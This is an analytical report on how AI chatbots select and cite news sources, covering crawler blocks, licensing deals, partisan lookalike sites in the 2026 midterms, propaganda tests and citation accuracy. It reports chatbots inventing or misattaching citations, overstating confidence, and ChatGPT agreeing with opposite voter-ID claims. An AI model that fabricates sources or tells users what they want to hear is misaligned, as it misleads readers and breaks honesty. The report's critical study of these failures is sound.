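The model can choose only from the pages that the search finds, and the search seems to cause more errors than the model's reading does. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* examined 1,497 wrong answers to questions based on same-day BBC articles in six languages. In 38.8% of them, the system had found nothing sufficiently relevant. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject but with different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct page. These percentages are approximate, because three language models classified the errors and agreed unanimously on just over half of them.

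These failures affect which outlets get cited. For questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the model answered from English shipping websites, which gave 10% to 12%. This case isn't evidence that the model is biased against Hindi newspapers, because its search may not have returned any. If it didn't, the data don't show whether the query was poorly worded or the index had few Hindi pages.

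Zhang and colleagues also found that the websites differed by at least 30% among Google search, AI Mode and Gemini, all from the same company. They think this is probably because AI products split a question into several narrower searches, but they couldn't check because they recorded only the links that users see. Someone could test this by entering the chatbot's own queries into an ordinary search engine. If the cited outlets came up, the narrower searches would explain the difference; otherwise, the cause would have to be the index or a later step.

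Websites that appear in both AI answers and ordinary search results tend to rank first in the ordinary results. This may be because a chatbot favours whatever its search puts at the top, or because both systems rate the same pages as relevant. The experiments described above varied the order to remove its influence, so their main results don't show how large that influence is.

### Page structure and readability

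Some publishers hope that simpler writing or tidier code will earn them more citations. Zhang and colleagues compared samples of 10,000 pages and found that those from AI products were easier to read and had slightly more structured code. The average reading level was grade 14.6 for AI products and 18.2 for search engines, according to the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

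The two distributions of grades were very similar, although their averages differed by nearly four school years. At any given grade, the share of pages at or below it differed by at most 8.2 percentage points. A small number of extreme pages may account for much of the gap in averages. For instance, if a program reads a 100-word menu with no full stops as one sentence, the first term of the grade formula alone adds 39 grades. The pages' code also differed little, with an average of 7 structural tags per page in one group and 6 in the other.

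The team also trained a program to distinguish websites that only AI products cited from those that only search engines returned. The features that influenced its predictions most were low popularity, the number of links to other websites and a .com address. But the program was barely useful. Its best version scored 0.76 for identifying AI-only websites on F1, a measure that combines how many of them it found with how often its "AI-only" labels were right. In the full dataset, AI-only websites outnumbered search-only ones by 37 to 25. If the test data had the same mix, a program that labelled every website "AI-only" would have scored 0.75.

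The analysis provides little evidence about the best-known news outlets, because the program left out every website that appeared in both kinds of search, probably including Reuters and the BBC. The page samples also excluded publishers that block crawlers. A difference between two groups of pages doesn't show that rewriting a page would get it cited. To test that, a researcher would have to rewrite a random selection of pages without changing their facts and compare how often chatbots cite each version.

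### Blocked crawlers and paywalls

A publisher can use robots.txt, a file that lists which crawlers may fetch a website's pages, to ask AI companies not to fetch its pages. FDD (2026), a think tank in Washington, quotes an estimate by the public relations firm BuzzStream that 71% of major news sites block the crawlers that collect pages for AI answers. FDD concludes that those publishers are preventing chatbots from citing them. This conclusion is too strong, because a crawler can ignore the file and a chatbot can obtain pages in other ways.

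Blocking kept the BBC out of some chatbots' answers but not others. In IPPR's British test in autumn 2025, the BBC appeared in none of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, but in 36% of Perplexity's and 52.5% of Google's AI Overviews. Reputation can't explain the difference, because the BBC's reputation was the same everywhere. The comparison between Google's two products is especially useful because, as Tobitt reports, publishers could at that time withdraw from Gemini without affecting their place in Google search, but couldn't withdraw from AI Overviews on the same terms. OpenAI told City AM that it respects the BBC's decision to keep its content out of ChatGPT (*BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources*).

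Perplexity cited the BBC heavily even though the BBC blocks its crawler. The internet company Cloudflare has accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity says it follows robots.txt. It says it also relies on outside crawling companies, and has changed its contracts so that those companies follow the file too.

The February 2026 test with questions from BBC articles supports the same conclusion. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2% and Claude in none. GPT-5 and Claude still answered 85% and 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so they must usually have found the facts elsewhere. A reader who checks the links in such an answer will see a secondary account and may not learn that the BBC reported the story.

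A paywall matters less if the publisher gives the AI company access. The publisher of the Financial Times has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which may be why OpenAI's models cite the newspaper so often.

### Licensing deals

AI companies pay some publishers for the right to use their articles. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) reports about 280 deals between rights holders and AI companies by April 2026. It lists OpenAI agreements with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Le Monde, News Corp and Axel Springer, the German owner of Business Insider. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) adds Time and Prisa, which owns the Spanish newspapers El País and AS. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) adds The Atlantic.

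So at least eight of the 20 news outlets that OpenAI's models cited most in spring 2025 had deals by then. The table compares their shares of each provider's news citations in Yang's data.

| Outlet with an OpenAI deal | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 12.2% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Financial Times | 7.0% | outside top 20 | outside top 20 |
| Time | 3.9% | outside top 20 | outside top 20 |
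| El País | 2.5% | outside top 20 | outside top 20 |
| AS | 2.4% | outside top 20 | outside top 20 |
| The Atlantic | 1.5% | outside top 20 | outside top 20 |
| Le Monde | 0.8% | outside top 20 | outside top 20 |
| Business Insider | 0.4% | outside top 20 | 0.9% |

Together, the eight outlets with deals received 30.7% of OpenAI's news citations. Eight is a minimum, because these works don't list every agreement. If Reuters, Axios, TechRadar and the Guardian also had deals by then, there would be twelve outlets, with 61.9% of the citations.

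The match is a correlation, but six of the eight outlets were outside the top twenty for both Google and Perplexity, which should also have cited them often if they were simply the best sources. However, the providers received different questions and use different search systems, and either difference could produce the same pattern.

Deals with AI companies explain other cases less well. OpenAI's deal with News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million, but none of News Corp's titles was among OpenAI's 20 most cited news outlets. The Sun, a News Corp title, appeared in only 1% of ChatGPT's answers in IPPR's British test. Time had a deal with Perplexity but wasn't among Perplexity's 20 most cited outlets either. The Guardian received a larger share of Gemini's publisher links than of ChatGPT's, which its deal with OpenAI can't explain.

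A deal could also increase citations without any favouritism in the ranking, either because the publisher has opened its website to crawlers or because its contract requires links. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* counted 484 websites that stopped blocking GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for training data, between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. Some agreements require OpenAI to link to the publisher when ChatGPT uses its material.

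IPPR's *AI's got news for you*, which includes the British test, describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices" about news. IPPR worries that if licensed outlets appear more prominently, smaller and local publishers will lose out because they are less likely to be offered deals. OpenAI says that ChatGPT draws on a broad range of public sources relevant to the question. Neither position can be checked without knowing how OpenAI treats its partners' pages during a search.

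### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation makes a prediction that the others don't, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Explanation | Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers certain names | Swapping the names on the same articles changes its choice | Confirmed for news in two experiments, but not in a live chatbot |
| Publishers block crawlers | A blocked outlet disappears only from products that respect the block | The BBC's absence from ChatGPT and Gemini fits, as does its presence in AI Overviews |
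| Licensing deals favour partners | A partner's share rises after it signs, and only with that company | Mixed comparisons at single points in time |
| Chatbots rewrite the question | Ordinary search returns the cited outlets when given the chatbot's queries | Zhang and colleagues suggest it but didn't test it |
| Search rank matters | Moving the same page up the list makes a citation more likely | Cited sites often rank first, which has other explanations |
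| Page style matters | Rewriting a page with the same facts changes how often chatbots cite it | Small differences between groups of pages |

The prediction about licensing would be fairly easy to test. A researcher could ask ChatGPT and Gemini the same news questions every week and wait for a publisher to sign with OpenAI. If the publisher's share of citations then rose in ChatGPT but not in Gemini, and similar outlets without deals stayed level, the deal would be the likely cause. To find out whether the deal worked by opening the website to crawlers, the researcher would also need to follow a publisher that stopped blocking them without signing a deal.

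Outsiders have a harder time separating the effects of the search from the model's preferences. OpenAI or Google could save the pages found for each question and have the model answer again from the same pages with the outlets' names hidden. If Reuters then received a smaller share of the citations, its name would be part of the reason for its lead; if its share stayed the same, the search or the articles themselves would explain it. Independent researchers can run this experiment only on systems they assemble themselves, which may not choose sources the way ChatGPT or Gemini does.

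## Partisan and state-run sites presented as news sources

Most of the outlets in those experiments were established ones whose names a model could recognise, but chatbots can also cite sites with no track record. A partisan lookalike site presents itself as independent local news but serves a party, a candidate or a political group. Some governments run or fund news sites that serve them in a similar way. A chatbot can list either kind beside the Associated Press, and readers can't tell from the link who is behind the site.

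Lookalike news sites, which journalists call "pink slime" after a cheap meat filler, are older than chatbots. Alex Mahadevan, director of the media literacy project MediaWise, told Interlochen Public Radio (2026) that they existed before 2016 but have become very easy to set up. The same report describes Metric Media, a network that created an estimated 1,200 supposedly local sites and used them to promote right-wing candidates, attack their opponents and advance corporate clients' interests. The Tow Center's *“Pink Slime” Partisan journalism and the future of local news* found both progressive and conservative funders behind such sites, although Metric Media accounted for the vast majority. Most of the sites carried no locally reported stories.

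The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election* (2026) reports that several conservative "local" sites, including The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier, named their parent organisation, Lincoln Media, only deep in their privacy policies. Another site, the California Courier, says on Facebook that its mission is transparency, but its website gives little information about its owners.

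### Why a few pages can dominate a local subject

Researchers call a subject with little reliable material online a data void. Anyone who publishes a few pages on such a subject can supply much of what a search finds. A city council race, for example, may have only a handful of pages about it, some of them bare lists of candidates. A new site has little chance of influencing an answer about a presidential election, because thousands of established pages already cover it.

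A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a search finds *N* relevant pages, *k* of them come from one partisan network, and the chatbot cites *m* pages at random. The chance that it cites the network at least once is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{N}{m}$$

where the brackets stand for the number of ways to choose *m* pages. If five of 200 pages belong to the network and the chatbot cites three, the chance is about 7%. If five of eight pages belong to it, the chance is 98%. Chatbots don't choose at random, but the example shows that a lookalike site can appear in most answers even if the model has no preference for it.

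The decline of local newspapers makes such gaps more common. *Micro-Targeted Pseudo-Local News*, an analysis of Metric Media, describes how these networks move into places that have lost their papers and benefit from the trust people have in local media. A surviving paper may also put its election coverage behind a paywall or block AI crawlers, while people who run a site to persuade voters have good reason to keep it free and open to crawlers.

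Chatbots' narrow search queries could add to the problem. A search for a candidate's name and "affordability plan" will favour pages that best match those words. A campaign's supporters can write pages on exactly that subject, while a local reporter may have covered it in two paragraphs of a longer story.

### The lookalike sites in the 2026 midterms

On 30 October 2026, four days before the American midterm elections, the public radio network NPR reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly cited partisan sites presented as news sources. Its journalists wrote 37 questions and put each one once to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on 22 and 23 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), 19 of ChatGPT's answers cited at least one article from a single network of websites that mostly promoted Democrats. Seventeen of these answers cited sites posing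 as local news outlets, and the other two cited the network's state-level sites.

When asked which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, credited him with the "Most detailed published affordability plan" and linked to the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon's operator describes it as a site that reports on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but NPR found that it had published 16 stories, all about McCann.

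The Beacon could show that McCann had a plan, but because it covers only one candidate, it couldn't show that the plan was more detailed than anyone else's. That comparison was the part of the answer most likely to influence a voter. If McCann's opponents had described their plans only in speeches, a chatbot that relied on web pages could wrongly conclude that they had none.

The Beacon was one of ten "local news" sites, each devoted to one Democrat in a competitive House race. The ten belonged to a group of 37 sites identified by the digital security firm VisionHeight. The group also promoted candidates for state and local office, and a few nonpartisan candidates, such as judges. Registration and certificate records show that all 37 sites were set up on 15 September and all but one were registered within eight minutes, which is strong evidence of a single operator. The sites were therefore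 about five weeks old when ChatGPT was citing them.

Nobody has established who that operator was. JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona Democrat whom the network promoted, denied being behind the sites and said she didn't know who was. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee also denied involvement. McCann and three Democratic fundraising groups didn't respond to NPR. The sites' content doesn't prove that the candidates or the party took part, since a supporter could have published all of it without asking them.

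The articles may have been accurate. Most of the sites published openly partisan material and linked to sources such as congressional voting records. The operator misled readers by presenting advocacy as the work of a newsroom. Renée DiResta, who studies online influence campaigns at Georgetown University, told NPR that campaigns can reasonably adapt their messages for chatbots, but that posing as a news outlet crosses a line. DiResta said the operator should have disclosed the funding, or at least the link between the sites.

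A reader could also mistake the network's sites for independent sources. Each of the ten House candidates had a second site, which published opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. If a chatbot cited both sites, a reader would see what looked like a news report and a separate commentator reaching the same conclusion, although one operator had probably published both.

ChatGPT's rate of about one in two applies only to questions like NPR's. The journalists asked about the kinds of race that the network covered. Some questions were about five city council candidates in Michigan who had appeared on one of the network's sites, the Wolverine State Report, and ChatGPT cited that site every time. If NPR asked about each candidate separately, those answers account for five of the 19 that cited the network. Even for similar questions, a sample of 37 is too small to distinguish a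 true rate of 40% from one of 60%.

NPR asked each question only once, so some of the citations could have been chance results. After OpenAI responded to its findings, NPR ran one query five more times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon in every answer, though only some of the answers repeated that McCann had the most detailed plan. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, found that many of the pages in ChatGPT's searches turned up in only one run out of 20. We would expect ChatGPT to keep citing the Beacon if few other sources answered the question. However, NPR repeated only one query, and five citations in five runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 57%.

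Gemini cited none of the network's sites and declined to answer seven of the questions. The sites were also missing from Google's AI Overviews and from the first page of its search results. Gemini may have avoided them only because Google's search had already filtered them out. VisionHeight found that in early October at least one of the sites had appeared on Google's first page, above Ballotpedia, a nonprofit reference site on American elections. Google told NPR that it had detected a policy violation and taken "swift action", and that its AI features rely on its search engine's ranking systems, which block spam. If Google removed the sites before 22 October, Gemini had no opportunity to cite them. A test of how well the two models recognise such sites would have to give both the same pages.

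OpenAI told NPR that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can judge for themselves, and that the company acts when others report problems. It's unclear what OpenAI changed in this case, and ChatGPT was still citing the Beacon after the company replied. Citing a range of sources also helps readers less when few independent sources cover a race.

Earlier audits would probably have missed this network. Yang found that chatbots rarely cited low-quality news outlets, but identified news outlets from existing lists. A newly created site won't be on those lists, so it would count as an unclassified website. A few dozen citations also wouldn't stand out among hundreds of thousands. A chatbot can therefore score very well on average source quality and still rely on a lookalike site when a voter asks about a particular race.

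### NewsGuard's audit of seven chatbots

NewsGuard had found the same problem in other products a month before NPR's report, in an audit it published in Politico Magazine on 25 September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of 168 answers from seven chatbots (48.2%) cited at least one partisan lookalike site. Only one of those 81 answers identified a cited site as partisan.

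The low rate of disclosure is the more useful result. A chatbot can have a good reason to cite a partisan site, such as to show what a candidate's supporters say, but the reader needs to know that the site is partisan. Without that information, voters receive "partisan talking points in the guise of neutral news summaries", according to the Politico article quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

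The 48.2% is harder to interpret. If every chatbot received the same questions once, NewsGuard asked only 24, so the result depends heavily on which races it chose. Auditors who know where lookalike sites are active can ask about those races to see whether chatbots cite the sites as news sources. This is a sensible stress test, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary voters see such links. If lookalike sites covered one in 20 of the races people ask about, and chatbots cited them in half of their answers on those races, the sites would appear in 2.5% of all answers about races.

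For the same reason, the similar results from NPR and NewsGuard don't show that chatbots generally cite lookalike sites in half of their election answers. Together they show that the problem isn't confined to one product or one network.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells reliability labels for news sources. Its staff decided which sites counted as partisan lookalikes, and a high figure helps to promote its product. The count could still be correct, and outsiders could check it if they had the list of sites and the answers, but NewsGuard's interest is a reason for a group without one to repeat the study.

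SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026), which summarizes the Politico article, says that the disguised sites are "shaping" chatbots' responses. Counting citations can't establish that. To test it, a researcher would need to remove the disguised sites from the search results and see whether the answer changed.

### How chatbots handled false claims from foreign states

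Foreign state media are a similar concern. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, warns that state-backed outlets increasingly imitate legitimate media and try to rank high in search results, often so that AI models will repeat their claims. NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots on such claims in July 2026, and the results, published in August, were fairly reassuring.

For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one asking neutrally whether the event had happened and the other assuming that it had. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, and NPR collected results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and the Russian search engine Yandex.

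In one of the false stories, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine for Russia's shelling of a historic Ukrainian monastery in June. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six chatbots corrected the premise.

On average, the chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reach the right conclusion. To compare the chatbots with search engines, NPR used a looser standard, under which an answer failed only if it didn't challenge the story at all. A page of search results failed if all its relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines by this standard.

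Under the looser standard, a search engine could pass because of one good link that the reader might never open, and a chatbot could pass with a caveat near the end of its answer. Meta AI, for instance, accepted a claim that the French magazine *Le Point* had reported thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The magazine had published no such report, but the answer did not mention until its sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

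The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rates as ordinary search results. So the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they used their sources rather than from avoiding state media. When asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT said the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, not from audited data. An audit that only counts links would count that answer the same as one that repeated the numbers as fact.

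Claude cited state-aligned sources more often when it failed to debunk a story than when it succeeded. These sources may have misled the model. Alternatively, few reliable reports may have been available on the stories it got wrong, which would explain both the errors and the citations.

The summaries shown above search results did worse than the chatbots, and they failed to challenge false stories more often than the ordinary links did. Google's AI Overviews debunked most of the stories, Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on few answers. Google objected that many of the "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions. Such questions are suitable for testing resistance to propaganda, though their rarity weakens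 any estimate of everyday accuracy.

These results are compatible with the lookalike cases. NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories, and an attack on a famous monastery attracts many reporters, so a chatbot could often find a reliable account to check the false one against. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. But few reporters will check a flattering article about a city council candidate. The results apply only to English. NPR describes research in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese.

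NewsGuard's commercial interest is less of a worry here. The company sells protection against unreliable sources, so it would have gained more from finding that chatbots were easy to fool.

### What NewsBench counts as a failure

In May 2026 the company Forum AI released NewsBench, a test of how chatbots handle news. The company put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok and collected 12,542 answers. It reported that 90% of the answers to questions about the midterm elections were flawed.

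Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* counts an answer as flawed if it gets a fact wrong, clearly favours one political side or links to a news outlet that a foreign government controls. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of election answers contained at least one factual error. At least 54% of election answers therefore failed only because of political bias or their sources, so the 90% counted as flawed is not the share that were factually wrong.

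Answers that cite excellent sources can still be biased or inaccurate. Forum AI gave the chatbots two prompts with opposing claims, that voter ID laws protect democracy and that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with whichever claim it received and Grok took the right-wing position both times, so both failed the neutrality test, while Claude and Gemini passed. Claude also had the highest average score for source quality, but 41% of its answers contained a factual error, compared with 9% of ChatGPT's.

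AI judges graded the answers. Forum AI adjusted the judges until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. An answer failed overall if it failed any one of three tests, which makes it more likely that a sound answer would wrongly fail. If each test wrongly failed 5% of sound answers, and the mistakes were independent, about 14% would fail overall.

About 15% of all answers cited at least one foreign state-controlled outlet. Among answers about foreign policy, the share was 35% overall, 51% for ChatGPT and 44% for Grok. Some of these citations are hard to defend, such as when Claude cited Global Times, a Chinese state tabloid, on what form of government the United States has, and ChatGPT cited the same paper on the Uighur genocide. But a Chinese state outlet can be a proper source for what the Chinese government says, and the percentages count such citations together with those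 that rely on the outlet for facts.

Counting answers with at least one bad link also makes chatbots that cite more pages look worse. Suppose 4% of every chatbot's links on foreign policy lead to state media. An answer with seven links would then have a 25% chance of including at least one such link, and an answer with 15 links would have a 46% chance. In Allaham and Diakopoulos's data, Gemini averaged about seven sources per answer and ChatGPT about 15, so part of ChatGPT's high figure could be due to its longer lists, as could part of NewsGuard's 48.2%.

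NewsBench has no comparison with ordinary search, so its 51% doesn't show that ChatGPT exposes people to more state media than Google would. NPR's smaller test made that comparison and found similar rates. A user could still reasonably be unhappy with the number of links to state media in both chatbots and search engines.

### Party websites and the user's own politics

A partisan source can be the best one for a question about what a party believes. In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) measured how often chatbots cite a party's own websites and how often they cite sites where anyone can publish. In May 2026 they asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash about the positions of five American and eight Japanese parties. They used 33 questions per party and three user profiles, which produced 3,861 answers.

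The study calls a party's official websites primary sources. For American parties, their shares of citations were:

| Model | Questions about Republicans | Questions about the other four parties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 19.8% |

The study groups the Democrats with the Green, Libertarian and Constitution parties as the opposition, so its figures don't compare Republicans with Democrats alone. News outlets write little about the three small parties, whose own websites may be the main source on them. If all four parties received the same number of citations, GPT-5's average of 86.8% implies that the Democrats' share was at least 47%, even if the small parties' shares were all 100%. GPT-5 therefore probably cited the Democrats' own pages more than the Republicans'. For Claude and Gemini, the Democrats' share could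 be as low as the Republicans'.

Mochizuki and Noguchi conclude that questions about governing parties are easier to manipulate because the answers rely more on outside publishers. The American data include only one governing party, so the difference there could come from something particular to Republicans, such as how the party's website is built, rather than from being in power. The difference between governing and opposition parties was smaller in Japan, where the study included two governing parties.

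News media and companies supplied only 21.8% of GPT-5's citations on Republicans, and sites where anyone can publish supplied almost none. About two-thirds must therefore have come from government sites, academic sites or rival parties. The government sites could include the White House's, which a Republican administration runs but the study would class as neutral and hard to manipulate. If so, the 10.3% would understate how much GPT-5 relied on the governing party's own account.

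Freely published sites made up at most 0.1% of GPT-5's American citations and 12.9% of Gemini's. This seems to contradict NPR, which found lookalike sites in ChatGPT's answers and none in Gemini's. The results may differ because national parties publish their positions on well-known websites, while a candidate in a local race may have only a campaign page. The study also used AI models to sort publishers into categories, and people decided only when the models disagreed, so it would have counted a lookalike site as news media if both models labeled it that way.

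The user's politics had no consistent effect on which sources the models cited. Mochizuki and Noguchi told the models that the user was a well-informed progressive, a well-informed conservative, or someone neutral who knew little about politics, and the mix of publishers was nearly identical for all three. For the American questions, Cramér's *V*, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.02 for the user's profile and 0.33 for the choice of model. Claude and Gemini cited slightly different kinds of source depending on whether the user's ideology matched the party's, with effects of about 0.1.

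The categories are too broad to rule out every kind of personalisation. If a model linked conservatives to Fox News and progressives to CNN, both links would count as news media and the mix of categories would look the same. A written profile may also affect a chatbot less than months of saved conversations would. For lookalike sites, though, the result suggests that a user's politics make little difference to whether a chatbot links to them. A conservative in Kalamazoo who asked ChatGPT about affordability may have been just as likely as a progressive to receive a link to the Beacon.

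## Checking whether the cited page supports the answer

Claim support means that the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. ChatGPT cited the Kalamazoo Beacon on Sean McCann's affordability plan, but the page didn't support everything ChatGPT said about the plan. The same can happen with a link to Reuters, so readers have to check the cited page whoever publishes it.

A reader can check first whether the link opens, then whether the page is the original or a copy, whether it contains the claim, and whether the answer keeps the page's qualifications. This order saves time because a reader who can't open the page has nothing to compare with the answer.

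### Does the link open?

In February 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools passages from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Their report, *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, found that more than half of the answers from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links. Grok 3 received 200 passages, and 154 of its citations led to error pages.

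An error page doesn't prove that the chatbot invented the link, since the publisher may have moved or deleted the article. But readers may blame the publisher either way. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini gave links to pages that never existed. NRK worried that on polarising subjects, readers would think it had quietly removed a story.

Other links open but are little help in checking the answer. Grok 2 often linked to a newspaper's homepage instead of the article, and some links lead to a paywall. An article behind a paywall may support the claim well, but a reader without a subscription can't confirm it.

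Dead links can also distort scores for source quality. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, rated 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. They gave each reference one to four points on each of five criteria. A page that didn't exist got the lowest score for accuracy and relevance, but they still scored its date, authority and purpose from the details available. An invented article credited to a famous journal could therefore score 14 out of 20, higher than the average of 11.65 for references from one of the chatbots, Hunyuan-TurboS. An audit of source quality should report dead links separately.

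### Is the page the original or a copy?

News articles often appear on several websites, because publishers license them to portals such as Yahoo News and other sites copy them without permission. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but in the Columbia test ChatGPT cited Yahoo News's copy of a USA Today article. The Texas Tribune had a partnership with Perplexity, yet Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies for three of the ten Tribune passages, and the free version linked to an unofficial copy for one.

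A copy of a page can support a claim word for word but lack a correction later made to the original. A reader who sees the original and the copy side by side may also take them for two independent sources.

Sometimes the cited page only repeats a claim from another page. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied partly on a Wikipedia page, which it named but didn't link to. Wikipedia attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a Le Monde article. That article was behind a paywall, so a reader who traced the claim this far still wouldn't know who had made it.

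The Columbia researchers tested how well the eight tools could identify an original article from a passage. They used passages from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, for a total of 1,600 queries across the tools. More than 60% of the answers were wrong, ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, signalled doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones, but also more wrong ones, because they more often gave a definite answer.

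These figures don't measure how often links fail in ordinary answers, because finding the source of a quotation is a different task from answering a question, and the researchers ran each query only once. They also used only passages whose original appeared in the first three results of a Google search, so Google was bound to do well by comparison. The test is better evidence that the tools of early 2025 seldom reported when they couldn't find a source.

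Licensing deals may affect how often a chatbot cites a publisher, but they didn't guarantee accurate citations in the Tow Center test. Time, which had deals with OpenAI and Perplexity, was among the publishers that the tools identified most accurately. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner had a partnership with OpenAI, but ChatGPT identified only one of the newspaper's ten passages and gave no link for that one. With ten passages, the 95% interval for ChatGPT's success rate is about 2% to 40%. The test can show that a deal sometimes fails to produce correct links, but not whether deals help on average.

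### Does the page contain the claim?

A cited page may lack the claim even if it is on the right subject. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, documented many examples when it tested four chatbots with the BBC and other members in May and June 2025. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), describes an answer in which ChatGPT correctly told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the first pope from Latin America, but linked to the Wikipedia article about Yle. The same answer said Francis was the current pope, although he had died the month before.

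Yle's journalists called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give the impression of research without supporting the claim. Other unsupportive citations are harder to spot. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave detailed figures and cited two sources, but many of the figures were in neither. A reader who only skimmed the sources could easily have assumed the figures were there.

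A page can also contain the claim and still be poor evidence for it. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, and cited a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity told Radio France that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla could provoke hostile reactions, but it had taken this from a satirical column.

A source also can't support a claim about something it doesn't mention. Perplexity found nothing about Musk's gesture on the website of a Georgian broadcaster, but answered that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

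### Does the answer keep the qualifications?

Many misleading sentences differ from their source by only a few words. The table gives four examples from the EBU and BBC study.

| What the source said | What the chatbot said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Police began a new investigation while Peter Sullivan's appeal against a murder conviction was under way | Police reopened the investigation after his exoneration (ChatGPT) | The order of events |
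| The French politician Jordan Bardella lacks "preparation" | Bardella lacks "experience" (ChatGPT) | The criticism |
| A Czech politician gave an interview about NATO | NATO membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history" (Copilot) | An opinion became a fact |
| The United States imposed tariffs on Canada and Mexico for failing to act on fentanyl trafficking | The tariffs covered goods including "fentanyl-related items" (Gemini) | The reason for the tariffs became their target |

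The first change suggests that the police waited for the court to clear Sullivan before looking for anyone else. The BBC journalist who reviewed the answer called it unfair to the police force and said it would lead to a complaint if the BBC published it.

A chatbot's answer can leave out the limits of a study it cites. For example, a paper might find that a voter ID law had no detectable effect on total turnout in one state. If the chatbot cites the paper for the claim that voter ID laws don't reduce turnout, it has left out the state, the word "total" and the possibility that the effect was too small to detect. Most of the key words still match the paper, so the citation appears to support the claim.

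### Measuring support across a whole answer

Researchers summarise these checks with two measures:

$$\text{share of sentences supported} = \frac{\text{sentences that their links support}}{\text{all sentences that make a factual claim}}$$

$$\text{share of citations that support} = \frac{\text{citations that support their sentence}}{\text{all citations}}$$

Liu and colleagues, whose figure of 51.5% was an average of the first measure, call the two citation recall and citation precision. Their average for the second was 74.5%. Suppose a chatbot answers the voter ID question with these five sentences and six links, all invented for this example:

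| Sentence | Links | What the linked pages say |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Georgia asks people who vote in person for photo identification. | 1 | Page 1 says so |
| 2. A study of ten elections found no fall in total turnout. | 2, 3 | Page 2 reports the finding; page 3 is about registration deadlines |
| 3. The laws don't deter older voters. | 4 | Page 4 says the study had too few older voters to tell |
| 4. Supporters say the laws prevent fraud. | none | |
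| 5. Courts have upheld some of these laws and struck down others. | 5, 6 | Page 5 reports a law upheld; page 6 reports one struck down |

The links support sentences 1, 2 and 5, which is 3 of the 5 sentences, or 60%. Sentence 4 is probably true, but it counts as unsupported because it has no link. Links 1, 2, 5 and 6 support their sentences, which is 4 of the 6 links, or 67%.

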